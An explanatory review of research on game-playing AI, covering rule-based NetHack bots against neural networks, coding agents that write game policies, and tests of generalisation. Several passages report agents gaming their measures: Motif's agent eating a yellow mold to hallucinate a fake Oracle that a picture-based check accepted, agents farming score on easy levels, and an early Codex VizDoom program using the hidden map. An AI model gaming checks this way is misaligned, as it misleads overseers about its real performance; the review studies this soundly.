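- *Reinforcement learning.* The network continues to imitate AutoAscend but also plays games of its own and learns from the score. In the hierarchical versions, this affected how the network carried out a strategy but not how it chose one.

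They trained each version six times, for 48 hours on one graphics processor, and tested it on 1,024 new games. The table gives mean scores, with medians in brackets.

| Agent | Imitation only | Imitation plus RL |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 658 (403) | 1,204 (779) |
| LSTM with hierarchy | 931 (614) | 1,551 (972) |
| Transformer and LSTM | 1,318 (914) | 1,326 (887) |
| Transformer and LSTM with hierarchy | 1,151 (731) | 1,346 (894) |
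| AutoAscend | 8,556 (4,918) | – |

Hierarchy raised the LSTM's mean score by about 40%. An LSTM with an equally enlarged output stage but no hierarchy did no better than the original, so the gain didn't come from the extra parameters. With imitation alone, using a transformer raised the score more than hierarchy did, but adding hierarchy to the transformer lowered its score. Piterbarg and colleagues' explanation is that the LSTM had trouble learning AutoAscend's games at all, so the strategy labels helped it, while the transformer was already overfitting, learning details that didn't carry over to new games. RL also helped the LSTMs a great deal but helped the transformers little or not at all.

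The best network's mean score was still less than a fifth of AutoAscend's. A larger network or more training games would not have closed the gap. Doubling the transformer's size from about 50 million parameters to 99 million made it perform worse, and as the number of training games grew towards 100,000, the mean score levelled off at around 1,000.

These networks had little computing time, and Piterbarg and colleagues deliberately left out tricks specific to NetHack, so better imitators are surely possible. But AutoAscend is inherently difficult to imitate because it chooses keys partly from stored information, such as the contents of another level or the time of its last prayer, so the same screen can require different keys. A network that copies the keys has to reconstruct that information.

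### Which explanation fits best?

AutoAscend started with knowledge that a network would take a very long time to discover. Hambro and colleagues point out that a programmer could type in facts from the NetHack wiki, such as the strength of each kind of armour, but nobody had a good way to give those facts to an RL agent. The HiHack results only partly support this explanation. The networks that imitated AutoAscend had access to billions of decisions based on that knowledge and still played badly, so the form the knowledge takes evidently matters.

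Long games make learning harder still. Half of the HiHack games lasted more than 27,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 10,000 steps away counts for less than 0.01% of its value, so training gives an agent almost no incentive to prepare for it. AutoAscend doesn't need to predict distant rewards, because its programmers already knew which goals, such as finding Minetown, were worth pursuing.

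The lack of hierarchy mattered too. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, tested this with language models instead of networks built for the game. They wrote 78 *skills* in code, such as exploring a level, fighting at close range or leaving a shop. They had 14 language models play using single keypresses, skills or both, without training them on the game. They also trained two small models with PPO under each condition. Progress in the table runs from 0% at the start of the game to 100% for ascending, and the last column shows one of the trained models, Qwen-3.5-4B.

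| Actions available | Progress, untrained | Dungeon level, untrained | Dungeon level after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypresses only | 0.69% | 1.19 | 1.54 |
| Both | 1.88% | 2.79 | 4.97 |
| Skills only | 1.98% | 2.88 | 5.51 |

Skills nearly tripled progress without training, and across the two trained models they made the gain in depth from RL 7.2 times as large. But the agents with skills had the advantage of seeing more of the game, because every agent made the same number of decisions per update and one skill can carry out many keypresses. The skills also contain their designers' knowledge of how to explore and fight, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from hierarchy and how much from knowledge. The HiHack networks, which had the hierarchy without the hand-written code, gained much less.

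The score was a poor guide to winning. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* explains that agents can keep scoring by killing monsters on the easy upper levels, where new ones keep appearing. Good human players often avoid kills early on, because an experienced character attracts more dangerous monsters. An agent that maximised its score would never finish the game, because it could always collect more points.

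People exploited the score as well. Some teams made their agents stop playing once they had scored enough, or kept weak characters near the surface, where many starved. In Piterbarg and colleagues' tests, the neural agent with the highest score averaged dungeon level 1.09, so it hardly ever left the first floor, while AutoAscend averaged 3.10. The misleading score helps explain why neither side made much progress towards winning the game, but not why networks lost the contest, which was decided by that same score.

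*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* proposes rewarding an agent for each new square it sees. The total reward for exploring is finite, so a large enough bonus for ascending would make winning the best policy. An agent trained this way went deeper into the dungeon, although the paper's interface improvements only modestly increased how much it explored.

A language model can also be used to create the reward. In *Motif*, Martin Klissarov and colleagues used one to compare pairs of game messages and pick the message in each pair that better indicated progress. They trained a second network to predict these preferences and used its output as the reward for an RL agent. An agent trained on this reward alone got a higher game score than one trained directly on that score.

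Motif also reached a 40% success rate at finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Earlier methods had mostly failed this task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the agent had learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate. Hallucination makes every monster keep changing its appearance, and eventually one next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The task's success check relied only on the picture, so it counted this as a success. The 40% therefore doesn't measure how well Motif explored the dungeon. A designer could correct the check by testing for the real Oracle.

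Limits on what they could see and do also held back some agents. Many earlier networks couldn't read the menus they had opened. The usual set of actions included "eat" but often left out the letter needed to choose a piece of food, as *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) points out, so an agent could starve with food in its pack. The 2021 contest allowed the full keyboard, and KakaoBrain built separate outputs for choosing items, but the starter network that many entrants used had a restricted set of actions.

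Too little training is harder to rule out. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, September 2026) describes a network that learned Craftax, a simpler game partly modelled on NetHack, from scratch with PPO. After 20 billion steps it got 71% of the maximum possible return. KakaoBrain had used half that many steps per network, so the amount of experience alone doesn't explain KakaoBrain's result. Learned agents can also do well despite permanent death and randomness. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) reports that a self-taught engine won 90 of 100 games of Slay the Spire, a card game with both features, at a very high difficulty setting. The engine trained on 13.8 million games, but like AlphaZero in chess, it also searched before each move and could examine up to 262,000 positions. None of the neural agents in the NetHack Challenge planned ahead in this way.

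The evidence best supports a combination of prior knowledge and hierarchy as the explanation. AutoAscend's developers encoded their knowledge of the game in routines that could run for hundreds of steps. Neither the strategy labels nor the copied keypresses gave a network the same advantage.

### Other contests between rules and learning

Rule-based bots don't always win when both sides play the same game with the same time to move. The table lists the winners of several programming contests.

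| Contest | Winner | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Pommerman, 2018 | Team from IBM Research | Tree search |
| NetHack Challenge, 2021 | AutoAscend | Hand-written rules |
| Lux AI, season 1, 2021 | Toad Brigade | Network trained by RL |
| Lux AI, season 2, 2023 | ry_andy_ | Hand-written rules |
| microRTS, 2023 | RAISocketAI | Network trained by RL |
| Lux AI, season 3, 2025 | Frog Parade | Network trained by RL |

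In Pommerman, two teams of two players drop bombs on a small board. A bomb takes several steps to explode, so an agent that explores at random keeps blowing itself up and may learn never to use bombs. The IBM team's program searched a few moves ahead and then assumed a single pessimistic future, which let it look far enough ahead to predict explosions. The team took first and third place. Skynet, one of the better entries that used learning, needed a hand-written filter to block moves that led to certain death.

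The other two contests use strategy games similar to StarCraft but smaller. Scripted agents won most of the microRTS contests until 2023, when Scott Goodfriend's RAISocketAI became the first deep RL agent to win. Goodfriend attributed the win largely to further training on particular maps. Hand-written bots could also have been specialised for particular maps, but their programmers would have had to do more work for each new one.

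Neural networks won the first and third seasons of the Lux AI competition, while a rule-based agent won the second, which had a larger map and games of up to 1,000 turns. Larger and longer games are slower to simulate and give a learner later feedback, which probably helped the rule-based agent, as it did in NetHack. However, each season had new rules and different entrants, so three results aren't enough to establish the cause.

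### Does the rule-based lead still stand?

Two bots had won an older version of NetHack before the 2021 contest. One of them, SWAGGINZZZ, won in 2019 in 7 minutes and 15 seconds. pellsson explains in *SWAGGINZZZ* that a person first steered the character for six minutes in search of a fountain. The bot then used a cluster of computers to predict the game's random numbers, and so the outcome of each action. The game's developers soon closed that loophole.

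Early language models were far weaker than AutoAscend. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first language-model agent to play the game without training on it. The agent could call on hand-written skills. BALROG, a set of game tests for language models, lists OpenAI's o1-preview as the best early model on its *NetHack Learning Environment* results page, with average progress of 1.57%. GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with Cupiał and colleagues' skills, compared with 3% when it had to choose every keypress.

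On September 21, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt, playing a dwarven Valkyrie on a public server and finishing in 37,140 turns (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). In January, Kenny had believed that a language model would need a carefully handmade *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game, but Astra wrote the harness itself and Kenny didn't read the code. The harness included helper programs for tedious tasks and stored notes in files, so Astra didn't have to keep the whole game in one conversation. Astra could also consult NetHack's source code.

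AutoAscend never achieved this, so rules written by people no longer lead on the contest's most important measure. They still lead networks trained only on NetHack, since none of the networks described above came near AutoAscend's score. Cupiał and colleagues' trained models went deeper than AutoAscend, reaching an average level of 5.86 at best, but with an average score of only 1,016 and in a version of the task that doesn't vary the starting character. Astra is also hard to count as a victory for learning over rules, because some of the code it played with was written by a trained network, much as people wrote code for AutoAscend.

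One win in three attempts with an easy character is also weak evidence of reliability. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) judge in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that both the bots and the AI agents had won narrowly, with lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. Their company, Antithesis, makes software that tests other programs by exploring what they can do. In November 2026, they reported that this software could find a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons. AI coding agents helped write the partial instructions that guide it, and search fills in the rest. But the software can return to an earlier moment in a game when a path fails, so it doesn't face permanent death, which ended all of AutoAscend's promising games.

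## Can AI coding agents write rules that match trained networks?

GPT-6 Astra wrote helper programs for its NetHack win, but it still chose what to do as the game went on. In other experiments, a language model writes the whole policy beforehand as a program, which then plays alone. By late 2026, programs of this kind matched or beat standard RL baselines in many games after far less play. They did worse in games with complicated rules. They also did worse in most tasks that involved controlling a simulated body joint by joint, when they had no automatic tuning or simulator to plan with. Most of the comparisons favour the programs by leaving out the language model's prior knowledge and how much computing it used.

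### Learning by editing code

Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, calls this process *heuristic learning*. It began as a way to test EnvPool, software for running game environments. Running a neural network for every test took too much compute, so Weng asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write rules that needed less. A *coding agent* is a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the results.

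A simple request for a strategy that solves Breakout gave mediocre results. The low score didn't show whether Codex had misunderstood the controls, misread the screen or chosen a poor plan. Weng then asked for a whole cycle of work:

1. Try the controls and record how the game responds.
2. Write code that finds the important objects.
3. Write a policy and play full games with it.
4. Save the scores, logs and videos.
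5. Use them to work out why the policy failed.
6. Edit the code.
7. Simplify it, and run *regression tests* to check that nothing that used to work has broken.
8. Return to step 3.

The coding agent changes the program, its tests and its notes, while the language model's weights stay the same. An RL algorithm usually learns from the reward alone, but a coding agent can also watch a video of the game. For example, it can see that the ball is stuck in a loop and change the rule responsible.

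### From 387 to 864 in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bats a ball at a wall of bricks. Clearing the first wall brings the score to 432, and clearing the second brings it to the maximum of 864. Codex located the ball and paddle by their colours, then worked out which of the console's 128 bytes of memory stored their positions. Its policy predicted where the ball would come down, allowing for bounces off the side walls, and moved the paddle there. An early version scored 99 and an improved one scored 387.

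| Gain | What was going wrong | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 387 to 507 | The ball was repeating a path that hit no new bricks | After 1,024 steps without a point, aim up to 12 pixels to one side of the predicted landing point, then to the other |
| 507 to 839 | The paddle moved too far ahead of fast, low balls | Aim for where the ball will be in three steps instead of six |
| 839 to 864 | The sideways aim made the paddle miss late in the game | After the first wall, reduce the sideways aim as the ball gets close, and allow for a short delay in the paddle's movement |

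The last rule reduces the paddle's sideways offset over the final eight steps before the ball arrives. A 12-pixel offset falls to 6 when the ball is four steps away and to 3 when it is two steps away. The ball still leaves at a new angle, but the paddle is less likely to miss it.

The score of 387 was misleading because the policy was already good at returning the ball. Codex found the loop in the video and the log of the last few dozen steps, whereas a person might have kept improving the policy's accuracy. The final version scored 864 in all three test games. Codex then replaced the code that read the console's memory with code that found the objects on the screen, and this version reached 864 after seven games and 14,504 steps. Weng warns against treating those figures as the amount of play needed to learn from scratch, because Codex had already worked out the rules using the memory.

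People had already written rules that nearly solved Breakout. Gulrez and Mansell's best score was 862, and *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) describes a hand-written agent that averaged 553 over 100 games and scored 856 at best. That agent lost points because the paddle behaves oddly near the right-hand wall. A learner that first imitated the agent and then learned from its own games averaged 787 and reached 864. Codex's contribution was therefore to find and fix the last few faults without a person's help, though its three games are a much smaller test than 100.

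### All 57 Atari games

Weng then ran the same process on the 57 Atari games commonly used in research. Codex worked on each game six times, three from screen images and three from the console's memory, for a total of 342 runs. It received no hints during the runs, could not train a neural network or read the game's source code, and was limited to 20 million frames per run. The table compares its median human-normalised score across games with the scores of two standard versions of PPO.

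| Steps of play | Programs using images | Programs using memory | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 0.32 | 0.26 | Lower than either |
| About 10 million | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.88 and 0.92 |

The programs improved faster at first, but PPO had overtaken them by about step 10 million. Taking the better input type for each game gives the programs a final median of 0.83, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for PPO. Taking the best single run for each game raises the programs' median to 1.18, but choosing the luckiest of six runs inflates the result.

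Results also varied widely between games, which the medians do not show. The programs did relatively well in Asterix, James Bond, Centipede, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis. PPO was far ahead in Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up 'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner.

In Montezuma's Revenge, where points are very rare, one run produced a program that scored 400. The program replays a fixed 1,769-step route of 86 *macro-actions* (short sequences of button presses) and hardly responds to the screen. Machado and colleagues' Brute works the same way, and sticky actions would probably make this program fail too. If each macro-action starts with a new button, the chance that all 86 would start on time is 0.75<sup>86</sup>, or about 2 in 100 billion. A one-frame delay wouldn't always ruin the route, but the program can't recover if it does. Weng presents this as a limit of the method and suggests that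 such games need programs that can search, remember and resume an interrupted plan.

### Is the real advantage cheaper maintenance?

Weng argues that many old rule-based programs were strong enough but too hard to maintain. A programmer would add a rule for one case and break another, and after enough patches nobody dared delete anything. A coding agent can rerun all the tests after every edit and merge several patches into one simpler rule. It can also save an old skill as a test or a replay, so that a later edit cannot remove the skill unnoticed. Neural networks, by contrast, are prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on something new overwrites something learned earlier.

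The Atari runs are only indirect evidence for this argument, because each produced a program for one unchanging game and nobody measured how much work it would take to keep the program working for years. Weng also expects an agent to lose control of a program when too many of the program's parts depend on one another, so 80 tangled lines can be harder to maintain than 500 well-organised ones. Some tasks may not suit rules at all. Weng cannot imagine an agent solving ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, with pure Python code and no neural network.

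### Programs against reinforcement learning

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, tested a simpler process called PromptPO on 19 tasks. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, receives Python descriptions of the observations, actions and reward, but no information about how the environment responds to actions. It writes ten policies, then the system runs them all and gives the model feedback on the best one. The model writes a short assessment and tries again.

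| Tasks | Number | PromptPO compared with the best RL method |
|---|---|---|
| NoiseWorld, a set of random grid games | 5 | Equal |
| Point Maze, where a ball must reach a goal | 1 | Equal |
| Meta-World, a simulated robot arm | 4 | Better on one, equal on three |
| Insulin dosing, epidemic policy and traffic | 3 | Better on two, equal on one |
| MuJoCo, a set of simulated bodies with joints | 6 | No worse on two, worse on four |

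PromptPO matched or beat the best RL method in 15 of the 19 tasks. In two of those 15, both methods failed because they never learned to visit two special squares before the goal. Telling PromptPO's model about the squares was enough for it to write a successful policy. PromptPO's main advantage was how little experience it needed. In 11 tasks, it used less than a tenth as much as the RL method.

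In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on six Atari games with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model wrote a program, watched it play one game and revised it, repeating this for 20 games. In Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, the best programs beat a PPO agent trained for 20 million steps, but they lost to it in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. In most games, the model found its best program within 60,000 steps. These scores are from the best single game in each run, so some may be partly due to luck.

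One of the Pong programs moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The model changed the target to

predicted height = current height + 5 × vertical speed,

and reduced the distance at which the paddle could stop from 8 pixels to 4. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next game.

In 72% of the experiment's 360 games, the score was below the best so far in the same run. If the 20 scores in a run differed only by luck, the share would be higher, about 82%, because new records become rarer as a run goes on. It is more worrying that in 28% of games the score fell by more than a quarter from the game before. No program crashed or chose an illegal action, so these drops came from worse strategies in working programs. The system always revised the latest program, even after a bad change, but kept a copy of the best one.

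Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether programs would still work after the game changed. In Flappy Bird, the player flaps to steer a falling bird through gaps between pipes. The model wrote programs for the normal game, and the researchers then tested them under eight changes to the game's physics and layout. All three of the best programs survived the full 20,000 steps under four of the changes, including stronger gravity and a narrower gap. In five cases where a program failed, the researchers used feedback from the changed game to adjust the numbers in its code and left the rest of the code alone. This restored full survival in three cases and helped in the other two. The method could not handle reversed gravity, because a bird that falls upwards needs a different rule.

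### Why the studies disagree about simulated robots

In MuJoCo, the agent controls a simulated body by choosing how hard to turn each joint. PromptPO did badly on these tasks, while Weng reported scores comparable to those of deep RL. Most of the disagreement probably comes from whether the program could plan in a simulator and how its numerical values were set. The table compares results for HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner with two legs, and Ant, which has four legs. The test settings differed, so only large gaps are meaningful.

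| | Codex | Code to Control | PromptPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the program plan in a simulator? | Yes | No | No |
| What set the numbers? | Codex, with some automatic search | Random search | The language model |
| HalfCheetah | 11,837 | 3,959 | Below the RL baseline |
| Ant | 6,006 | 1,004 | Below the RL baseline |

Codex first wrote a walking rhythm for Ant, with the legs on each side swinging in opposite phase, and improved it until it scored 3,162 points. Codex then added planning. At each step, the program tries several dozen sequences of small corrections to the rhythm in a copy of the simulator. It makes the first correction from the best sequence, then plans again. The first version with planning scored 3,636 and a later one reached 6,146, though part of that gain came from a faster walk. In one of the settings, the program compared 48 sequences of eight steps each, or 384 simulated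 steps for every real one. Weng's total of 106,300 steps does not include them.

Ahmed and colleagues had no simulator to plan with, but they did fit their numbers automatically. A language model wrote a list of features φ(o, t), which depend on the observation o and the time t. Examples include the tilt of the body, the difference between the limbs and a regular rhythm such as sin(ωt). The controller then sets the joints to

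action = clip(W φ(o, t)),

where W is a table of weights and "clip" keeps each command within the allowed range. Random search tries small changes to W and moves towards those that score better. The strongest Tetris programs used the same division of labour, except that people chose their features.

The scores for these controllers do not all measure forward movement alone. HalfCheetah earns reward only by moving forward, and its controller moved it 212 metres in 1,000 steps. Ant also earns a reward for every step on which it stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns about 1,000 points, close to the controller's score. The controller for Humanoid, a two-legged body, scored 473 even though the body typically ended slightly behind where it started.

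A simulator alone isn't enough either. Ahmed and colleagues quote scores of only 893 on HalfCheetah and 1,305 on Ant for a general planner with access to the true simulator. Codex's program probably did better because it planned small corrections to a walk that already worked. PromptPO had neither a simulator nor automatic fitting. Its model wrote simple controllers that push each joint in proportion to its error, then adjusted their strength based on the results. This worked well on the robot arm, where an action moves the hand instead of turning individual joints.

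### Games with opponents

An opponent makes writing a policy harder because the best move depends on what the other player will do. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) first addressed a more basic problem, illegal moves, which caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in one chess competition. The researchers had the same model write code to check its moves, revising the code whenever a mistake got through. The finished checkers allowed no illegal moves in tests on 145 text games.

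The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete policies for 16 one-player games. These programs earned an average reward of 0.870 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2, which was set to reason at length before each move. GPT-5.2 did better in five games, the programs did better in three, and they tied in eight, so the average makes the programs look stronger than they were. Lou and colleagues did not try complete policies for two-player games, where they expected a policy would need to search through possible replies.

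In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote such policies for two small games. Their system keeps a group of programs, works out the best mixture of them, and prompts a language model to write a new program that beats that mixture. The new program then joins the group. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, a program's score was its average winnings against 43 older bots, with a penalty for being easy to exploit. Their best version scored 122, while a similar system that trained neural networks scored −532. In repeated Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker, the scores were 45 and −45.

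That neural system was a weak opponent, though. ContRM, an older method, scored 149 at rock-paper-scissors, and a language model that chose each move itself scored 155. CFR+, a standard method for solving poker games, scored 40 at Leduc hold'em and was harder to exploit than the programs.

### Competing with 1,920 human programs

*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, in which coding agents compete against programs that people wrote to win. The programs come from a Tsinghua University contest that has a new game each year. The benchmark, AAArena, contains 12 of these games and 1,920 of the entries. A coding agent receives the game's rules and the source code of the program ranked 40th. It can play 128 test matches against opponents of its choice and watch the replays. It can also test its program against every entry up to 16 times,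 and its best result counts.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with its Claude Code software was the strongest of seven configurations, coming first in six games. GPT-6 Sol and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, each came first in four. The table gives the best rank any configuration reached. "Rule size" counts the elements in each game's rules after the researchers rewrote them in a common formal language.

| Game | Rule size | Human programs | Best rank |
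|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 1,127 | 44 | 1 |
| SnakeGo | 1,538 | 141 | 1 |
| Rollman | 1,539 | 64 | 1 |
| MoneCraft | 1,823 | 112 | 1 |
| AntWar | 2,160 | 114 | 5 |
| LostSpace | 2,297 | 111 | 1 |
| AquaWar | 2,531 | 170 | 1 |
| Generals | 2,683 | 197 | 10 |
| Dorado | 4,241 | 323 | 2 |
| Miracle | 4,391 | 253 | 6 |
| LOTA | 4,513 | 200 | 15 |
| AntWar2 | 6,368 | 191 | 5 |

The agents placed first in five of the six games with the shortest rules but only one of the other six. Complicated rules may well be harder to turn into a good program, but the games with longer rules also had more entries, an average of 222 compared with 98, so first place was harder to reach. Longer rules also don't necessarily mean deeper strategy. By the same measure, chess has a rule size of 1,551 and Go only 501.

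More tests did not help GLM-5.3 much. Yang and colleagues gave it three times as many tests in four games where it had done poorly. It rose from 26th to 19th in Miracle and from 9th to 6th in AntWar2, but did not improve in Generals or LOTA.

A first-place finish is also weak evidence that a program would beat new opponents, because the agents tested their programs repeatedly against the same entries that decided the final ranking and could adapt to them. None of those entries was a trained network, so AAArena compares the agents' rules only with rules that people wrote.

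### How one program climbed from 41st to 2nd

GLM-5.3's work on Dorado shows what the edits were like. Each side in Dorado has a base and recruits heroes, who mine gold and fight. Gold pays for more heroes and for upgrades, and a side wins by destroying the enemy base. Several heroes at one mine produce no more gold than the best of them would alone. GLM-5.3 started in 41st place, and these were its main improvements:

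| Full test | Change to the program | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Keep mining, and attack only when the enemy base is weak | 36 |
| 8 | Stop counting dead heroes as miners, and spread the living ones out | 29 |
| 9 | Raise the penalty for sharing a mine from 2,000 to 5,000 | 18 |
| 10 | Keep track of when each mine opens and closes | 14 |
| 11 | Spend upgrades on two heroes while protecting income | 3 |
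| 16 | Counterattack with one hero, but only after sustained enemy aggression | 2 |

These edits included fixing a bug that counted dead heroes as miners, tuning the penalty, and a strategic idea, concentrating the upgrades, which brought the largest single gain, 148 Elo points. Among the ideas that failed, a team of four heroes dropped the program to 46th, and using the Sacrifice ability without conditions dropped it to 43rd. The agent went back to the program's best version before trying anything else.

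Replays seem to have helped the agents find such faults. When Yang and colleagues told GLM-5.3 only whether it had won each test match, it finished 11th instead of 1st in Pacman, 22nd instead of 9th in AntWar and 23rd instead of 15th in Miracle. The size of the effect is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs. In AntWar, GLM-5.3's rating was 238 Elo points higher with replays, but its rating in the main experiment was 345 points higher than in this one, under what appear to be the same conditions.

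### Combining written programs with search or training

*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the coding agent Codex with an automatic search in 14 small games, using a simple language for writing policies. In 20 minutes per game, Codex tested about 540 policies, while the search, which went through all short programs, tested about two million on a laptop. With the search's average score set to 1, Codex alone scored 0.76. When Codex wrote the outline of a program and the search filled in the gaps, the score rose to 1.23.

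In one of the games, a mouse presses a button to make cheese appear. The search found a policy that circles the button, pressing it until cheese fills the map, and only then collects the cheese. Codex on its own missed this strategy, and when the researchers asked it why, it usually said that it had framed the task too narrowly.

The combined method scored higher than PPO in ten games, lower in three, and tied in one. PPO still had a higher average across the games, mainly because of two of them. In one of those two, it learned to press a button faster than the policy language allowed. The comparison used each policy's worst result over several random starts, which may have hurt PPO, since its average result was often much better.

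In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) studied games in which players must cooperate with a partner they have never met. Self-play prepares networks poorly for this because a network and its copy develop habits that new partners don't share. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked V2, self-play networks averaged 172 points with their usual partner and 36 with a partner from a separate training run. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 198 with a copy of themselves and 191 with a partner from another run. Coding agents also beat the trained networks at working with new partners in the other five kitchens and in the card game Yokai.

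Networks did better in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other hints. The best networks scored about 24.5 out of 25 with copies of themselves, while no model's programs averaged more than 21.9. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write rules for everything a long series of hints implies. They therefore trained a network by self-play and added a second goal, to agree with a program's choice of move:

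loss = self-play loss + 0.2 × disagreement with the program.

The program followed written conventions that human players use. The resulting network scored 24.3 when paired with a copy of itself and about 22 with a bot that follows the same conventions. With that bot, the best program alone scored 20.3, and none of the ordinary networks reached 6. The network apparently got its habits from the program and played better because of training.

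### How fair are the comparisons?

Like Zhao and colleagues' Pong controller, the programs benefit from what the language model learned in training. Without internet access, PromptPO reproduced the standard layout of Point Maze from memory, so Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill replaced it with a new one. As another precaution, they used random NoiseWorld games, whose grids the model could not have memorised, but it still wrote standard route-finding methods from its training into its policies.

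Chirra and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, yet its programs beat the networks in all of them. The results therefore seem unlikely to come from memorised solutions, but general knowledge surely helps. Two runs of one model may cooperate well because they share assumptions about what a sensible partner would do. Programs by different models also worked well together, though those models had probably learned from much of the same text.

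Some researchers gave their programs help in reading the game. Ahmed and colleagues supplied the position, size and speed of each object, and advised the model to act on where objects were going, which fixed its Pong program. Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, gave even more help. They divided the policy into functions for the model to complete, suggested tunnelling through the bricks in Breakout, and wrote feedback for different levels of play. Their programs scored a perfect 21 in Pong and 353 in Breakout, where PPO scored 443. But help with reading the screen isn't always necessary. In Weng's Atari runs, Codex wrote its own code for finding objects, and the programs that used images did better than those that read the memory.

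The Atari settings also suited rules. Weng turned off sticky actions and frame skipping, and Gulrez and Mansell's controller had shown how much frame skipping can hurt a precise rule. But if the PPO agents used the usual four-frame skip, the same number of steps gave them four times as much game time as the programs had.

Counting only steps of play also leaves out the language model's computation. In AAArena, the seven configurations used between 260 million and 1,454 million *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. GPT-6 Sol used the fewest and still came first in four games, so using more tokens did not guarantee a better result. Ahmed and colleagues used only 487,000 tokens for all six Atari games.

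Comparisons of training time depend on how fast the RL program runs. Kuang and colleagues' system took 91 minutes to reach its Breakout score, and a standard PPO program took just over three hours, but they acknowledge that a faster RL program can reach a score of about 450 in 33 minutes. Written programs also run quickly once finished. Ahmed and colleagues measured 11 microseconds per action, compared with 77 for PPO and 1.3 seconds for a language model choosing each action itself.

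### Hand-designed, learned or both?

Codex's Breakout program is partly hand-designed and partly learned. It predicts how the ball bounces using geometry that people worked out and the language model learned from text. The rule for breaking loops came from watching the program fail. Weng chose the game, the feedback and the ban on neural networks, but none of the rules.

In Ahmed and colleagues' MuJoCo controllers, a language model chose the features, much as Samuel had for checkers, and random search learned the weights. GLM-5.3 picked Dorado's penalty of 5,000 for sharing a mine by trial and error, as a programmer probably would have. AAArena's best programs also use methods similar to those of human programmers. On average, explicit rules and hand-weighted scores made up 79% of their decision-making code, and most looked ahead only occasionally or not at all.

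These programs are readable, which makes some shortcuts easier to catch. Early versions of Codex's program for VizDoom, a first-person shooting game, used the game's hidden map and had special rules for particular random starts. Both shortcuts would have raised the test scores without improving general play. They were visible in the code, and the final version uses neither.

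## Do rules generalise better than learned policies when the game changes?

A readable program can still be limited to one game. Ahmed and colleagues' best Flappy Bird programs performed as well as before under half of the changes to that game, but Codex's program for Montezuma's Revenge followed a fixed route and could not adapt. Trained networks have also generalised poorly, and for several years researchers reported that programs coped better with unfamiliar versions of a game. Researchers later found that much of this advantage came from simpler inputs and slower, safer play, both of which are also possible with a network.

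### Easier games, lower scores

A lower score on a changed game is hard to interpret if the change also made the game harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by mostly simplifying the games. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, one removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw. In Space Invaders, one moves the player's shields sideways by one or three pixels, which people often don't notice.

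HackAtari's Pong variation freezes the opponent whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, which tests whether the agent relies on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. In the original game, the opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so its height is a good guide to the ball's. A network can therefore return the ball by following the opponent's paddle, as one Pong network from 2021 seemed to do. In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues showed that trained agents did depend on the opponent, because they played worse when it was hidden or its behaviour changed. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the network had been misleading, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles. Freezing the opponent would not affect the two-line rule for Pong, because the rule never uses the opponent's position.

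Blüml and colleagues tested agents that had trained on 200 million frames of each original game. Every type of agent scored lower on a set of about 30 variations of 17 games. IMPALA, an RL system with a more complex network than the others, still averaged above the human reference level. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. They use decision trees and receive a list of on-screen objects instead of pixels.

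To check that the variations were easier, the researchers recruited people online. The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a simplified version for 15. The study covered 15 games with one variation each.

| Player | Result on the 15 variations |
|---|---|
| People | Better on 13, slightly worse on Bank Heist, clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man |
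| IMPALA | Lost more than half its score on 10 |
| Other pixel-based networks | Generally larger drops than IMPALA |
| SCoBots | Lost less than 30% on 9 |

The Bank Heist variation adds police cars that chase the player constantly, so it is only partly a simplification. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maze changed, and the players may also have been tired.

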